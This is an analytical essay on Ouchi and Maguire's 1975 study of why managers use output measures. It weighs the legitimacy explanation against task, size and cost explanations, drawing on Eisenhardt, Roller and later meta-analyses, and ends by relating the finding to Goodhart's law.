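# Ouchi and Maguire (1975) on why output measures are used where they fit least

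## Two ways to control work, and when each fits

In *Organizational Control: Two Functions* (*Administrative Science Quarterly*, 1975), William Ouchi and Mary Ann Maguire concluded that managers watch how people work when they know which actions bring the desired result, and measure results when they need evidence of performance that others will accept as legitimate. Because others can accept output measures that describe the work badly, managers may use them even in those cases.

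The article belongs to organization theory, the study of how firms, agencies and other formal organizations work. In this field, "control" means whatever managers do to keep people working towards the organization's goals. Ouchi taught at Stanford's business school for eight years before moving to the University of California, Los Angeles. He became widely known in 1981 with *Theory Z*, a bestseller on what American companies could learn from Japanese management. Maguire is harder to trace, but Pascale and Athos, in *The Art of Japanese Management*, credit Maguire as co-researcher in the fieldwork for their study of Japanese and American firms. Ouchi had collaborated on that project at the recruitment stage.

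### Watching and measuring

Behavior control means watching how people work and correcting them. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, gives the example of a foreman in a parts warehouse, where "pickers" collect the items in a customer's order and "packers" check and pack them. The foreman watches the workers and sees who is doing the job well or badly. He asks one why they are doing a task a particular way, moves another to a different task, and occasionally confronts a troublemaker. Written rules set out what he may demand, and he and the pickers both know them by heart.

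Output control, which some later authors call "outcome control", means measuring the results of work regardless of the behavior that produced them. For example, a fruit grower who pays pickers by the crate counts the full crates in the evening and doesn't need to know how anyone placed the ladder.

Many workplaces use both forms of control. Ouchi's foreman also checks a record of each worker's output at the end of the day, to confirm what he has seen. Ouchi and Maguire found that the two forms varied independently, so each needed its own explanation. Earlier writers had treated them as substitutes, expecting a manager who did more of one to need less of the other. That view is natural if both serve the same purpose, since a foreman who has watched a picker all day learns little from the tally.

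Ouchi regarded close supervision as expensive. In the division that owned the warehouse, a purchasing staff of 22 bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while about 1,400 people stored and shipped them. Purchasing agents collect competing bids, so they need not study how a supplier makes a part, and their own manager can check whether they bought cheaply without following every step. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because storing and shipping goods takes many workers under any system of control, and managers made up a smaller share of the warehouse staff (150 of 1,400, or about 11 percent) than of the purchasing staff (3 of 22, or about 14 percent).

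### The idea of fit

The standard account of when to watch behavior and when to measure output goes back to the sociologist James Thompson's book *Organizations in Action* (1967). In this account, the form of control that fits depends on what a manager can know about the task. Behavior control fits when means-ends knowledge is good, meaning that the manager knows which actions produce the desired result and so can correct people's behavior. Later authors call such a task "programmable." Output control fits when output measurability is high, meaning that somebody can measure the desired result fully and precisely.

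Eisenhardt (1985) explains the reasoning in *Control*, a study of how stores pay their salespeople. People who understand a task well enough to program it can say exactly what the right behavior is and easily check for it. People who can state their goals clearly can measure outcomes. But a clear goal does not always make the outcome measurable, because the goal may take decades to reach.

Thompson's own account was broader. Nickols (2019) collects the numbered claims from Thompson's book in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*. According to those on assessment, assessors prefer an efficiency test (did the organization get the result at the least cost?) to an instrumental test (did it get the result at all?), and an instrumental test to a social test (do the people whose opinion counts think well of it?). Where the technology works reliably and conditions are stable, Thompson expected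 organizations to assess their units by past efficiency. Where organizations know they don't fully understand cause and effect, he expected them to assess whether a unit keeps to the rules, fills its quota or has the confidence of the units it works with, depending on how the organization coordinates the work.

Thompson also thought that organizations take most care to score well on the criteria that important outsiders can see most easily. When they believe their knowledge of cause and effect is incomplete, they look for "extrinsic" measures of their fitness, which lie outside the work itself. A school unsure how its teaching affects its pupils might, for instance, point to the number of families who apply. Organizations therefore have a reason to use visible measures when their understanding is incomplete. Eisenhardt describes Ouchi's 1979 table as a formulation of Thompson's link between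 task and control, but the table covers only the task, not the outside audience.

### Ouchi's four cases

Ouchi assumed that every system of control that works through prices, rules or targets requires someone to be able to measure the desired performance "with reasonable precision". He also assumed that managers can monitor essentially two things, employees' actions and the results. He then distinguished four situations, based on whether people know which actions produce the desired results and whether they can measure output, and gave an example of each.

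| | Good means-ends knowledge | Poor means-ends knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Output easy to measure** | Behavior control or output control (Apollo program) | Output control (women's boutique) |
| **Output hard to measure** | Behavior control (tin-can plant) | Clan control (research laboratory) |

In a tin-can plant, people understand the process completely, so someone who sees the workers and machines perform every step correctly knows, without looking at a single can, that the cans are good. The example is an odd choice for its cell, because cans are easy to count and inspect. Ouchi argues only that watching is enough in such a plant, not that measuring would fail. An aircraft mechanic working through a checklist would illustrate the cell better. The mechanic's supervisor knows the correct steps but can tell almost nothing about one afternoon's work from the absence of an accident.

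Buying dresses for a high-fashion boutique is the reverse. Nobody can say what makes a successful buyer, so no set of rules would assure success. But the boutique can measure each buyer's markdowns on leftover dresses, stock turnover, sales and profit margin. In Ouchi's example, the superior follows all of these figures together, which is sensible because a buyer who orders too little will have few dresses to mark down but also few to sell. Even with output control, the superior still orders corrections to the buyer's decisions.

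The Apollo moon program could have used either form of control. Engineers could specify each step of the journey, and the result was easy to measure because the capsule would either reach the moon and return or fail to. In such a case, Ouchi chooses between the two by cost. Even though the output measure would have been accurate, a single failure would have been so costly that elaborate behavior control was the better choice, with hundreds of ground controllers monitoring every step. Behavior control also allowed a controller who saw a wrong reading to act at once, whereas the outcome of a flight would be known too late to correct anything.

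Neither kind of control suits a research laboratory in a large corporation. No one can write rules that lead to scientific breakthroughs. The company can measure the ultimate success of a discovery, but its full value may not be clear for ten, twenty or even fifty years, and Ouchi would be wary of encouraging some scientists and discouraging others based on their results so far. The laboratory therefore relies on clan control, which works through selection, training and shared values and suits work in which managers can measure neither behavior nor output well. It recruits a select few whose long schooling has already taught them what to value. Scientists then maintain those values through rituals such as treating newcomers roughly in seminars, attending meetings of professional societies and writing articles for learned journals.

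According to Ouchi, hospitals work in a similar way. Even a dedicated attempt to audit many of their staff would fail, because it is often unclear how well someone has done, and teamwork obscures who contributed what. Doctors and nurses are therefore trained at length in both values and skills, and their certification covers integrity as well as competence.

Journal articles are easy to count, but in Ouchi's laboratory they matter as a ceremony that rewards the right attitudes. A laboratory that began ranking its scientists by how many articles they published would have moved from clan control to output control, even if the articles themselves stayed the same.

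Clan control requires members to share a broad range of values and beliefs, and because people acquire values slowly, the membership has to be stable. Ouchi saw a trade-off between trust and monitoring, in which an organization can accept vague assessments of performance only if its members want much the same thing. He thought that turnover and mixed workforces made the clan "all but infeasible" as the central form of control in modern organizations, though he also suggested that public agencies, service industries and fast-growing technologies should perhaps rely on it.

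Where neither prices nor a clan will work, Ouchi expected bureaucracy, meaning rules and supervision, to take over by default. He compared it to the catfish, clumsy and ugly but able to live almost anywhere. Bureaucratic rules set standards for output as well as conduct, so output measures can be used even for work better suited to a clan. Ouchi warned in the same article that control by poor measures does harm.

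### The table as a yardstick

Ouchi published the table four years after the study with Maguire, so the two of them had not set out to test it. This report uses the table to define "appropriate" control. Under that definition, output control is appropriate for a task to the extent that someone can measure the result the organization wants from it.

The table on its own is weak evidence about real organizations. Ouchi worked out its four illustrative cases by reasoning, without data on how canneries or laboratories run. The table also sorts tasks into "easy" and "hard" to measure, which hides the many jobs in between. A clinic, for example, can count the patients it treats but can hardly measure how much better off they are. Ouchi acknowledged that no accounting measure fully captures a department's performance, because many aspects of performance cannot be measured.

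Still, the table's logic is clear. Managers can use behavior control if they know which actions produce the desired results, and output control if they can measure those results. Both may be possible, as at Apollo, or neither, as in the laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with the older view that the two are substitutes.

To predict which form of control managers use, we also have to assume that they mostly choose the one that fits, either because they judge well or because organizations that choose badly suffer for it and change. If so, output measures should be common in work like the boutique buyer's and rare where outputs are hard to measure.

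The warehouse illustrates how this should look inside a single organization. Ouchi describes the foreman's task as much subtler than the picker's. The warehouse manager can judge a foreman partly by output schedules and budgets, but supervising him closely this way becomes very complex. The manager can avoid much of that effort by promoting only workers who are committed to the firm's objectives. Higher up, where a manager's results depend on many other people and may take years to appear, output measures should matter less still. Superiors should watch their subordinates' work when they know what good work looks like, and rely on selection and shared values when they don't. If managers rely on output measures most heavily in complex, interdependent work that they do not fully understand, the accuracy of those measures cannot explain their use.

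## What Ouchi and Maguire found, and their explanation from legitimacy

In a department store, a supervisor can watch clerks all day, but the work of the managers above them is harder to see. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, compared employees at five levels of this hierarchy. They collected questionnaires from 2,398 people, including 329 managers, in 197 departments of five stores, according to Roller (1995), in *Management and Supervisory Control*, a doctoral dissertation that reviews the research on control.

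The same survey almost certainly supplied the data for a companion paper on job satisfaction, which covers 2,398 employees of two retail companies. The employee counts match exactly, and the five stores could easily belong to two companies.

### Independent, with different causes

Roller traces the older view that watching and measuring are substitutes to the sociologist Peter Blau in 1956. If Blau was right, the two should be negatively correlated in the survey, but how closely a superior watched someone did little to predict how much that superior relied on measured results.

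This doesn't quite rule out substitution. Strict managers might both watch their subordinates more and count output more than easygoing managers do, while each manager counts a little less when watching more. The two tendencies could cancel out and leave no correlation.

Roller reports that output control rose and behavior control fell at higher levels of the hierarchy, and that employees lower down felt more controlled. The two forms of control could still be independent if both trends were modest, even though the pattern looks like substitution. If level had a correlation of 0.3 with output control and −0.3 with behavior control, for example, it would by itself produce a correlation of only −0.09 between them (0.3 × −0.3).

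The trends were probably not much stronger than that. Ouchi (1977), in *The Relationship Between Organizational Structure and Organizational Control*, reported that the 1975 study explained about 25 percent of the variance with task characteristics and other variables measured on individuals. If level was one of those variables, its correlation with either form of control was at most about 0.5, the square root of 0.25. Level could then account for a correlation between the two forms no stronger than −0.25.

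Ouchi and Maguire found that behavior control was more common where managers had good means-ends knowledge, and their explanation is that such managers can give appropriate instruction. A supervisor who has sold shoes for years might see a clerk bring out one pair at a time and suggest bringing three, while a supervisor just promoted from the accounts office might have no useful advice to give.

So far this agrees with the idea of fit. But Ouchi and Maguire attributed output control to the need for legitimate evidence, not to how well managers can measure results. On this view, managers watch people to correct the work and measure results to account for it to someone else.

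This would also explain why a company pays for both forms of control. Roller cites Govindarajan and Fisher for the view that organizations can rarely afford redundant signals, so a company that can use either form is unlikely to use both. But the signals are redundant only if the same person uses them for the same purpose. The warehouse manager, who wasn't there, may still learn a good deal from a tally that adds little to what the foreman has seen.

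The companion paper on job satisfaction also gives some reason to treat behavior control and output control separately. Behavior control was associated with low satisfaction only where employees saw the supervisor as unfair or inexpert. The effect of output control on satisfaction depended on how interdependent the job was with other people's work.

### Why a poor measure can still be useful

The argument from legitimacy starts with managers having bosses of their own, as most do. A department manager who wants to give a clerk a raise or protect the department's budget has to persuade someone who was not on the shop floor, and what the manager has seen there is hard to pass on.

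Ouchi described part of the difficulty in his 1979 article. Departments in a large corporation tend to develop their own jargon, which lets their members exchange complex ideas quickly but is of little use to anyone else. He suggested thinking of the accounting system as the smallest set of symbols that carries information relevant to every part of the organization. A newcomer can easily get this information, whereas a new senator needs years to learn the unwritten traditions of the US Senate. But such an explicit system conveys much less than insiders know.

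Some work is complex and depends on many people. A furniture buyer, for example, chooses a range, negotiates with suppliers, and relies on the advertising staff and the salespeople to sell what arrives. An executive two levels up can't tell from a description whether the buyer has done this well. The executive may not trust the buyer's manager either, since managers have favorites and a department to defend. So the manager's word counts for less when the work is hardest to explain.

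A sales figure avoids both problems. The executive can compare it with last year's figure and with other departments' figures, and it doesn't depend on the manager's opinion of the buyer. Sales may depend more on advertising or new houses nearby than on the buyer's skill, but the executive can still accept the figure, and a manager who presents it has done what people expect of a manager.

Complexity therefore makes output measures less accurate, but it also makes a manager's own judgment harder to defend, which is a reason to use the measures more. If the second effect matters more to managers, they will use output measures most in the work that those measures describe worst. They needn't be foolish or dishonest to do so, and they may know that the figures are poor.

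Some of Ouchi's later data fit this picture. In *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, Ouchi (1978) used data from 215 departments to examine how control at one level of an organization relates to control at the next. Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss, whereas behavior control showed almost no consistency between levels. He concluded that local conditions determine behavior control. This makes sense if numbers are what people at different levels have in common. An executive whose boss asks about sales can ask the department managers about sales too, but the behavior there is to watch differs from floor to floor.

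The same result would appear if head office ordered everyone to report sales, even if no individual manager needed the evidence. The result may also not be independent support, because Ouchi's 2,363 questionnaires are close enough in number to the earlier 2,398 that they could come from the same survey.

### Whether managers used the measures where they fit least

In the abstract of the 1975 study, Ouchi and Maguire connect output control with a manager's need for evidence, but they don't compare good measures with bad ones. People sometimes summarize the study more strongly, by saying that managers use output measures where they are least appropriate. That summary requires the further claim that the need for evidence is greatest where the measures are worst, which the argument about complexity gives a reason to believe. Ouchi cited the study in 1979 for the more modest point that many dimensions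 of performance "defy measurement".

The best evidence for the stronger claim is that output control increased at higher levels of the hierarchy. If fit alone determined the choice of control, we would expect the opposite, as in the warehouse, since tasks at higher levels of the stores were more complex. But level and complexity were so closely correlated that, as Roller notes, we can't tell from the study which mattered more.

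Results in a department store may also be easier to measure at higher levels. Two clerks may share a sale, or one may spend an hour with a customer who comes back to buy during the other's shift, so sales per clerk are a noisy measure. The department's total counts the sale correctly whoever made it, and the store's head has a profit figure. Output control may therefore have risen with level because it fitted better at higher levels. The study can't rule this out, and I think this is a serious weakness in the case that output measures are used where they are "least appropriate".

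Roller also reports that output control increased with the completeness of output measures. This finding comes from the 1977 study, in which Ouchi compared 78 department store companies. Roller describes these companies as part of the 1975 sample, which must be a mistake, since that sample had only five stores. If the finding had come from the 1975 data, it would be direct evidence against the claim that output measures are used where they are "least appropriate."

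Both results can be true. Companies with fuller measures may use them more, while managers within each company reach for whatever measures exist when they have to justify themselves. Measurability still seems to matter, since a manager can't present a figure that nobody collects, and Eisenhardt later found that the cost of measuring outcomes affects how stores pay their salespeople. The safer conclusion is that managers may use output measures even where these describe the work badly. Ouchi and Maguire did not examine how either form of control affected performance, so they could not show that managers who relied on output measures had chosen badly.

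### Who has to accept the evidence

In their abstract, Ouchi and Maguire mention a manager's need for evidence but don't specify who the evidence is for. The study is also commonly summarized as saying that managers produce numbers to satisfy outsiders. It is easy to read outsiders into the 1975 study because Thompson had already written about organizations trying to look good to important outsiders, and the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan soon built a theory around such audiences.

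The survey was poorly suited to testing this. Everyone who answered it was an employee, and if the five stores belonged to two companies, there were only two sets of owners and lenders to compare. The employees' positions in the hierarchy, however, varied a great deal. The most likely audience is therefore outside the manager's department but inside the company, such as the manager's boss or whoever decides on pay and promotion across departments.

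Ouchi's 1977 study is consistent with this explanation. According to Roller, Ouchi found that companies with more levels and more separate units had more complete output measures, and speculated that these companies needed measures they could compare across units. Such comparisons are useful mainly to people above the units, or at least outside them.

People inside a company can check its figures more easily than outsiders can. A store manager who doubts a department's figures can walk downstairs and look, or ask the other department heads, while a lender mostly has to accept them. We should therefore be careful about extending the study to reports that organizations prepare for the public. People inside the company can also do more with a bad measure, since a boss who accepts sales figures as evidence can base raises and promotions on them.

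### What a survey can show about motives

In his 1977 summary, Ouchi lists task characteristics and other individual-level variables as what explained control, and he doesn't mention a need for legitimacy. So he and Maguire probably inferred that need from the pattern of results and did not measure it.

Their wording also differs between versions. In the Stanford working paper of *Organizational Control*, they write that the two forms of control are "subject to different causal forces" and state without qualification that the need for legitimate evidence is the reason for output control. In the abstract that *Administrative Science Quarterly* published, they dropped the phrase about causal forces and introduced the explanation with "The evidence suggests". Twenty years later, Roller reports as a finding that output control increases with the need for legitimate evidence, which makes it sound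 as though Ouchi and Maguire had a scale for measuring that need.

Managers could also rely on output measures for other reasons. A manager who doesn't understand the work may turn to sales figures because there is nothing else to go on, even if nobody asks for a justification. Legitimacy and ignorance would both lead to heavy use of output measures in complex work, and the two explanations differ only in whether that use depends on managers having to justify themselves to others.

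A survey taken at one time also can't show which came first. Managers may come to understand the work by watching their people closely, so behavior control could be a cause of means-ends knowledge as well as a consequence. Similarly, once a store collects sales figures for every department, executives may start to expect them, and managers who never needed such evidence would then need it.

Together, the predictors explain 25 percent of the variation in how much control employees faced. Someone who used them all to estimate an employee's level of control would have a typical error only about 13 percent smaller than someone who guessed the average every time (the square root of 0.75 is about 0.87). That is respectable for a questionnaire, where some of the variation is noise in people's answers. But because the figure covers all the predictors together, it doesn't show how much of the variation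 has to do with legitimacy.

A more direct test would keep the work the same and change who the ratings are for. Researchers could ask managers to rate the same employees, telling half the managers that the ratings were for their own use and the other half that they would have to defend the ratings to an executive who had never seen the work. If the explanation from legitimacy is right, managers who expect to defend their ratings should rely more on sales figures, even when they know the figures are unreliable.

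## Rival explanations from task, size and cost

Managers may rely on output measures because measuring output is cheaper than watching employees work. Ouchi offered a similar explanation in 1977. From data on 78 department store companies, he concluded that a company's form of control is an adaptation to problems that come largely from its size. Larger companies used output measures more. A company's structure and the kind of customers it served together accounted for about a third of the variance in control.

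### Why size matters, and for whom

Suppose every manager in a store has ten direct subordinates. In a 40-hour week, a department manager could watch each clerk for up to four hours. The executive one level up is responsible for ten managers and a hundred clerks, and would have about 22 minutes for each. But measuring output gets cheaper per person as a company grows, because a system for recording sales costs about as much to design for 200 departments as for 20.

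The number of people under a manager could explain why output control increased with level in the 1975 study, even without any need for legitimate evidence of performance. Company size can't explain much of that pattern, since the survey covered only five stores.

But size may also create the need for legitimate evidence. The owner of a shop with six clerks has seen them work, and nobody else has to approve their raises. Ouchi found that size affected the use of output measures through the number of levels in the hierarchy, the number of separate units and how similar the tasks within a department were. Each extra level makes it harder for people at the top to watch the work and adds someone who has to rely on a manager's account of it.

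A researcher who holds size constant may also remove the effect of legitimacy. If large companies measure output more because their managers have more strangers to convince, comparing only companies of equal size would make that motive look less important than it is.

Size also seems to matter less outside department stores. Sihag and Rijsdijk (2018), in *Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes*, pooled 108 studies and found a statistically insignificant correlation of 0.05 between firm size and output control. Snell (1992), in *Control-Theory in Strategic Human-Resource Management*, surveyed executives in 102 firms and found that those in larger firms used "input control", meaning selection and training, more. But Ouchi's companies were all in one trade, while the pooled studies range from sales forces to software projects and alliances between firms. That mixture could hide an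 effect of size within each trade.

### Paying shop assistants

Eisenhardt tested a fuller explanation based on efficiency. It draws on agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent). A principal who can see what the agent does can pay for the right behavior. Otherwise, the principal can either buy more information, for instance by hiring another supervisor, or pay for results. Paying for results also has costs. Someone has to record the results, and because luck affects them, agents who dislike risk want extra pay.

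Suppose adequate supervision costs a shop $60 a week per clerk, while commission costs $15 in bookkeeping and $25 in extra pay to offset the clerk's risk. The shop should pay commission, even though a clerk's sales partly depend on the weather. If the shop moves to a single small room where the manager can see everyone, supervision might cost only $20, and a flat salary would be the better choice.

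On this account, a manager can sensibly use a measure that describes the work badly if better information would cost more. Eisenhardt notes that salespeople on commission usually don't choose the merchandise, its price or its advertising, yet their pay depends on how much they sell. She suggests that stores accept this mismatch because commission makes people work harder, which would be a reason to pay commission even if nobody had to be convinced of anything.

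Eisenhardt approached all 95 specialty stores in a suburban shopping center near San Francisco and received usable replies from 54. They sold clothes, cameras, toys and cheese, among other things, and had about eight employees on average. Store managers filled in the questionnaire, and in most stores one or two salespeople also answered questions about the job. Eisenhardt counted a store as using output control if any part of a salesperson's pay depended on personal results, usually sales, and as using behavior control if it paid a flat salary or an hourly rate.

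She predicted that four factors would make salaries more likely, and the results supported all four. A larger F statistic means stronger evidence that the predictor matters.

| What made salaries more likely | How Eisenhardt measured it | F |
|---|---|---|
| A programmable task | Little customer service, quick sales, short training | 27.8 |
| Ease of watching | Small floor area, few employees, few salespeople per supervisor | 6.1 |
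| Cost of measuring results | Small chain, private or family ownership | 4.7 |
| Uncertain results | Many local competitors, high failure rates in the trade | 3.6 |

The last of these was significant only at the 10 percent level. Together the four accounted for 49 percent of the variance in how stores paid, and adding the price of the goods and the share of men on the staff barely improved the prediction.

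The model classified 45 of the 54 stores correctly, or 83 percent. Guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 33 stores, or 61 percent. (Eisenhardt's text gives 57 percent for this baseline and 61 percent for random guessing, but the counts in her table show that she swapped them.) The model had an advantage in this comparison because Eisenhardt had fitted it to the same 54 stores.

Task programmability was easily the strongest predictor, but her measure of it allows another reading. In a shop where customers serve themselves, the assistant at the till has little influence on what they buy, so commission would be pointless. In a camera shop, a good assistant can persuade a customer to buy. Stores with more service may therefore have paid commission because sales were a better measure of the assistant's work there, rather than because the work was harder to watch. Both readings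 are about efficiency, but under the second, stores used output measures where they fit best, not where they fit least.

The result for cost is more ambiguous. Eisenhardt argues that large chains and public corporations can spread the cost of running a commission scheme. But they also have more people, further from the shop floor, who may want evidence of how a store is doing. Chain size and ownership could therefore roughly measure the need for legitimate evidence about as well as they measure the ability to spread costs, so this finding doesn't favor the cost explanation over legitimacy.

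### Are the two forms of control substitutes?

Eisenhardt concluded that stores substitute one form of control for the other, whereas Ouchi and Maguire had concluded that the two are independent. Her evidence was a correlation between two of the predictors. Stores where commission would have been expensive to run also tended to be easy to supervise. She took this to mean that small chains make up for the lack of commission by supervising more closely.

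But she measured the cost of commission mainly by the size of the chain, and the ease of supervision by floor area and number of staff. The correlation may show only that small chains run small shops, and we can't infer from it how much time their managers spent supervising staff.

Her measure of control has a similar problem. It classed every store as using either behavior control or output control, so none could score high on both. Yet most of the stores in the output category paid a salary plus commission, with commission making up at least 30 percent of pay. A manager who paid commission and also constantly corrected how staff greeted customers would count as using output control alone. Roller also objects to treating salary as behavior control and commission as output control, because how a store pays people doesn't show how it monitors and evaluates them.

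There is some other evidence of a trade-off between measuring output and watching the work. According to Roller, Ouchi's 1977 data showed that companies relied less on output control when they better understood how the work produced its results. But managers at those companies may have needed the numbers less, whether or not they watched the work more.

A much larger body of data points the other way. In 76 samples that included both forms of control, Sihag and Rijsdijk found an average correlation of 0.53 between them. This is hard to reconcile with either Eisenhardt or Ouchi and Maguire, because the correlation is neither negative, as substitution would imply, nor close to zero. Some of it may come from the questionnaires, because people who feel closely controlled may give high answers to every question about control. But this effect would have to be very large to turn a negative relationship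 into a correlation of 0.53.

Sihag and Rijsdijk go further and call the controls complements, meaning that each makes the others more effective, but their test doesn't establish that. They estimated each control's direct effect on performance, added the part that runs through its correlations with the other two, and took a total larger than the direct effect as a sign of complementarity. For output control, the total is 0.10 + (0.53 × 0.10) + (0.37 × 0.22), or about 0.23. But if organizations tend to use the controls together and each one helps a little, the total will exceed the direct effect even when no control changes how well another works. Testing for complements requires data on whether output control helps *more* where behavior control is strong, and few of the studies reported this.

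The simpler finding, that organizations which measure results a lot also tend to direct behavior a lot, still holds. It is easier to explain if the two kinds of control serve different purposes, as Ouchi and Maguire thought, than if managers choose the cheaper one. Legitimacy needn't be one of those purposes. For example, a sales manager might use monthly totals to find out who needs help and then sit in on that person's calls.

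### Work whose results are hard to measure

Eisenhardt's study of stores can't show what happens where output measures are poor, because sales were the main result of the work in all of them and were easy to record. She also chose retailing partly because competition there should push stores towards efficient practices, so a theory based on cost was more likely to find support in that shopping center than in a school or a government department.

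Snell's survey included more varied work. Executives used less output control in firms with more integrated work flows, and the clarity of performance standards mediated this relationship. This supports the idea of fit. If the need for legitimate evidence were the main influence, we might expect more output control in such firms, because interdependent work is hard to explain to anyone who hasn't seen it.

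However, efficient use of output control should also improve performance, and here the evidence gives less support to the idea of fit. *Executive Use of Human Resource Management Controls to Improve Firm Performance* (1991), a conference paper that probably draws on the same 102 firms, reports that the relationship between output control and return on assets became less favorable as performance standards became clearer. On the usual account of fit, clear standards make output control work. One possible reason for the result is that firms with falling profits tighten their targets, and can do so most easily where standards are already clear.

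Sihag and Rijsdijk's figures also show little sign that output control fails in work that is hard to measure. Its correlation with performance was 0.24 in new product development and 0.22 in sales. The correlation for behavior control was 0.11 in product development but 0.29 in sales, as we would expect if nobody can write down the steps to a successful new product. However, the estimate for output control in product development is imprecise, and most of the studies relied on self-reported performance. People who hit their targets may well report that they performed well, even if the targets left out part of the work.

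Roller's own survey comes closest to showing managers using output control where it fits least. He compared 57 departments in two hospitals by whether their work was simple or complex and whether output measures were available. He expected output control to be strong where work was complex and its results were measurable. Instead, its average score was highest, at about 4.9, in departments with complex work and no available output measures. Departments with complex work and available measures averaged 4.2, and those with simple work and no measures averaged 3.5. The survey also gave little support to the cost explanation, because neither the cost nor the availability of output measures predicted how much behavior control a department used.

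This finding is hard to interpret. A department can't control people by figures it doesn't have, so staff may have been reporting that supervisors judged them by rough impressions of results. The finding is also one of many from a long list of hypotheses, and Roller had predicted something else. He didn't ask whether supervisors had to justify their judgments to anyone, so even if the pattern is real, legitimacy is only one possible explanation.

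Managers may also use output measures simply because they like numbers. Steven Kerr (1975), in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, argued that organizations often reward one kind of behavior while hoping for another, partly because managers are fascinated by objective criteria. They look for simple, countable standards, which may work in the predictable parts of an organization but tend to misdirect people elsewhere. In one of his examples, universities hope for good teaching but mostly reward research and publication.

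Kerr considers it a mistake to rely on output measures out of fascination with objective criteria, whereas a manager who needs legitimate evidence may know the figure's limits. A dean who was merely fascinated by objective criteria would count a lecturer's articles even when forming a private opinion, while one who needed legitimate evidence would count them mainly when the decision had to go before a committee.

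### Changing the audience and nothing else

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to find out whether managers use a measure more when outside scrutiny increases while the task, the size of the organization and the measurability of the results stay the same. Outside scrutiny means having to justify decisions to people who have not seen the work. If task, size and cost fully explain the use of measures, or if managers simply like numbers, increased scrutiny should make no difference.

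One way to do this would be to ask managers to rate employees for different audiences, and a retail chain could try it with real raises. Suppose its head office starts reviewing managers' decisions about raises in half of its stores, chosen at random. The tills in every store already record each assistant's sales, so the review wouldn't change the measure's cost or accuracy, and the assistants' jobs would stay the same. Researchers could then check whether raises follow sales more closely in the reviewed stores. Head office would have to let managers cite any evidence they liked, because an order to use sales figures would produce the same result whatever the managers' motives.

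The most informative cases would be assistants whose sales are a poor measure of their work, such as someone who spends half the week arranging displays or dealing with complaints. A manager concerned with efficiency would have little reason to base that person's raise on sales. If managers did so anyway, and more often once head office began reviewing their decisions, then task, size and cost could not explain the practice.

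## What the finding adds to Goodhart's law

If managers base raises on figures that describe the work badly, employees have a reason to focus on improving the figures. The best-known account of what happens next is Goodhart's law, which in its original form is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

The economist Charles Goodhart (1975), in *Problems of monetary management*, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". He was writing about central banking, in the same year as Ouchi and Maguire's study. Britain had changed its approach to monetary policy in 1971, and Goodhart described the experience since then as "troublesome and at times unhappy". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) reports that policymakers had looked for monetary measures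 with a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets, and that the measures then broke down.

Most people know a shorter version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) and David Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) credit this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, but the later version of Manheim's paper, *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), credits a similar sentence to Keith Hoskin. The social scientist Donald Campbell, who Manheim thinks probably had the idea first, argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it encourages corruption and distorts the processes it is supposed to monitor.

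### Why a poor measure survives

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure when people use it as a target or for control. The popular version starts with a good measure, and Goodhart's own version starts with a statistical regularity. Ouchi and Maguire suggest that a manager might choose an already poor measure because other people accept it as evidence of performance.

The need to justify decisions to superiors could keep a measure in use after it fails. A central bank that uses money growth to predict inflation should stop using it once the predictions go wrong. But a manager who uses sales figures to justify raises can continue for as long as superiors accept them, so showing that the figures are inaccurate may not end their use. The manager also has little reason to stop employees from chasing the figures, because higher figures make the department look better.

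In the 1979 article, Ouchi suggested another way measurement could sustain itself. He argued that explicit monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy and leaves them complying without enthusiasm. They then need even closer supervision, so an organization that begins to measure people may have to keep doing so.

If managers need a measure mainly as evidence, some of the usual remedies for Goodhart's law become harder to use. Manheim suggests keeping measures secret, choosing them after the work is done, or picking among them at random, so that employees can't aim at them. He also suggests ratings by colleagues, which can capture things that counts leave out. But he warns that people may see each of these remedies as unfair. A manager can more easily defend a raise with a figure that everyone knew about in advance and that means the same thing in every department, but those features also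 make the figure easy to game.

### Parallel arguments

Ouchi's 1979 article cites the 1975 study on the limits of measurement. Later writers on Goodhart's law have made arguments similar to the legitimacy explanation, but seem to have reached them independently.

Manheim comes closest to Ouchi and Maguire's finding. In *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016), he argues that people use measurement to replace intuition, trust and an understanding of complex systems. For example, someone who doesn't know a student can check the student's boast against a test score. He writes that when people can't easily verify the data, they commonly choose measures that are easy to verify over measures that are useful. In a sequel, *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (2016), he adds that organizations without clear goals are full of people who need to justify themselves, and that metrics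 are an easy way to do it.

The sequel uses a table from James Q. Wilson's book *Bureaucracy* that is much like Ouchi's. It sorts agencies by whether anyone can observe what their staff do and whether anyone can observe the results. But neither the 2020 nor the 2023 version of Manheim's paper lists the 1975 study in its references, so his account parallels the study rather than applying it.

The finding has other parallels. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) summarizes the "audit society" view, taken from Michael Power and Strathern, that institutions rely increasingly on formal indicators because these are easy to read and to defend when someone demands an account. *The Cynical Explanation of Dysfunction*, a chapter of *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, starts by observing that people who design measurement systems sometimes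 carry on despite knowing that their efforts are unlikely to work. Each time they repeat the cycle, honest error becomes a less convincing explanation.

That several people arrived at similar ideas makes the explanation more plausible, but these are mostly arguments from experience, not tests of managers' motives.

### From a poor measure to worse work

Putting Ouchi and Maguire's explanation together with Goodhart's law gives an argument in five steps:

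1. An organization can't easily measure the result it wants.
2. Its managers adopt a measure anyway, because others accept it as evidence.
3. Rewards come to depend on the measure.
4. Employees move their effort to the work that the measure counts.
5. The result that the organization wanted gets worse.

The 1975 study supports only the claim that managers adopt measures as evidence, and only indirectly. The other steps need support from elsewhere.

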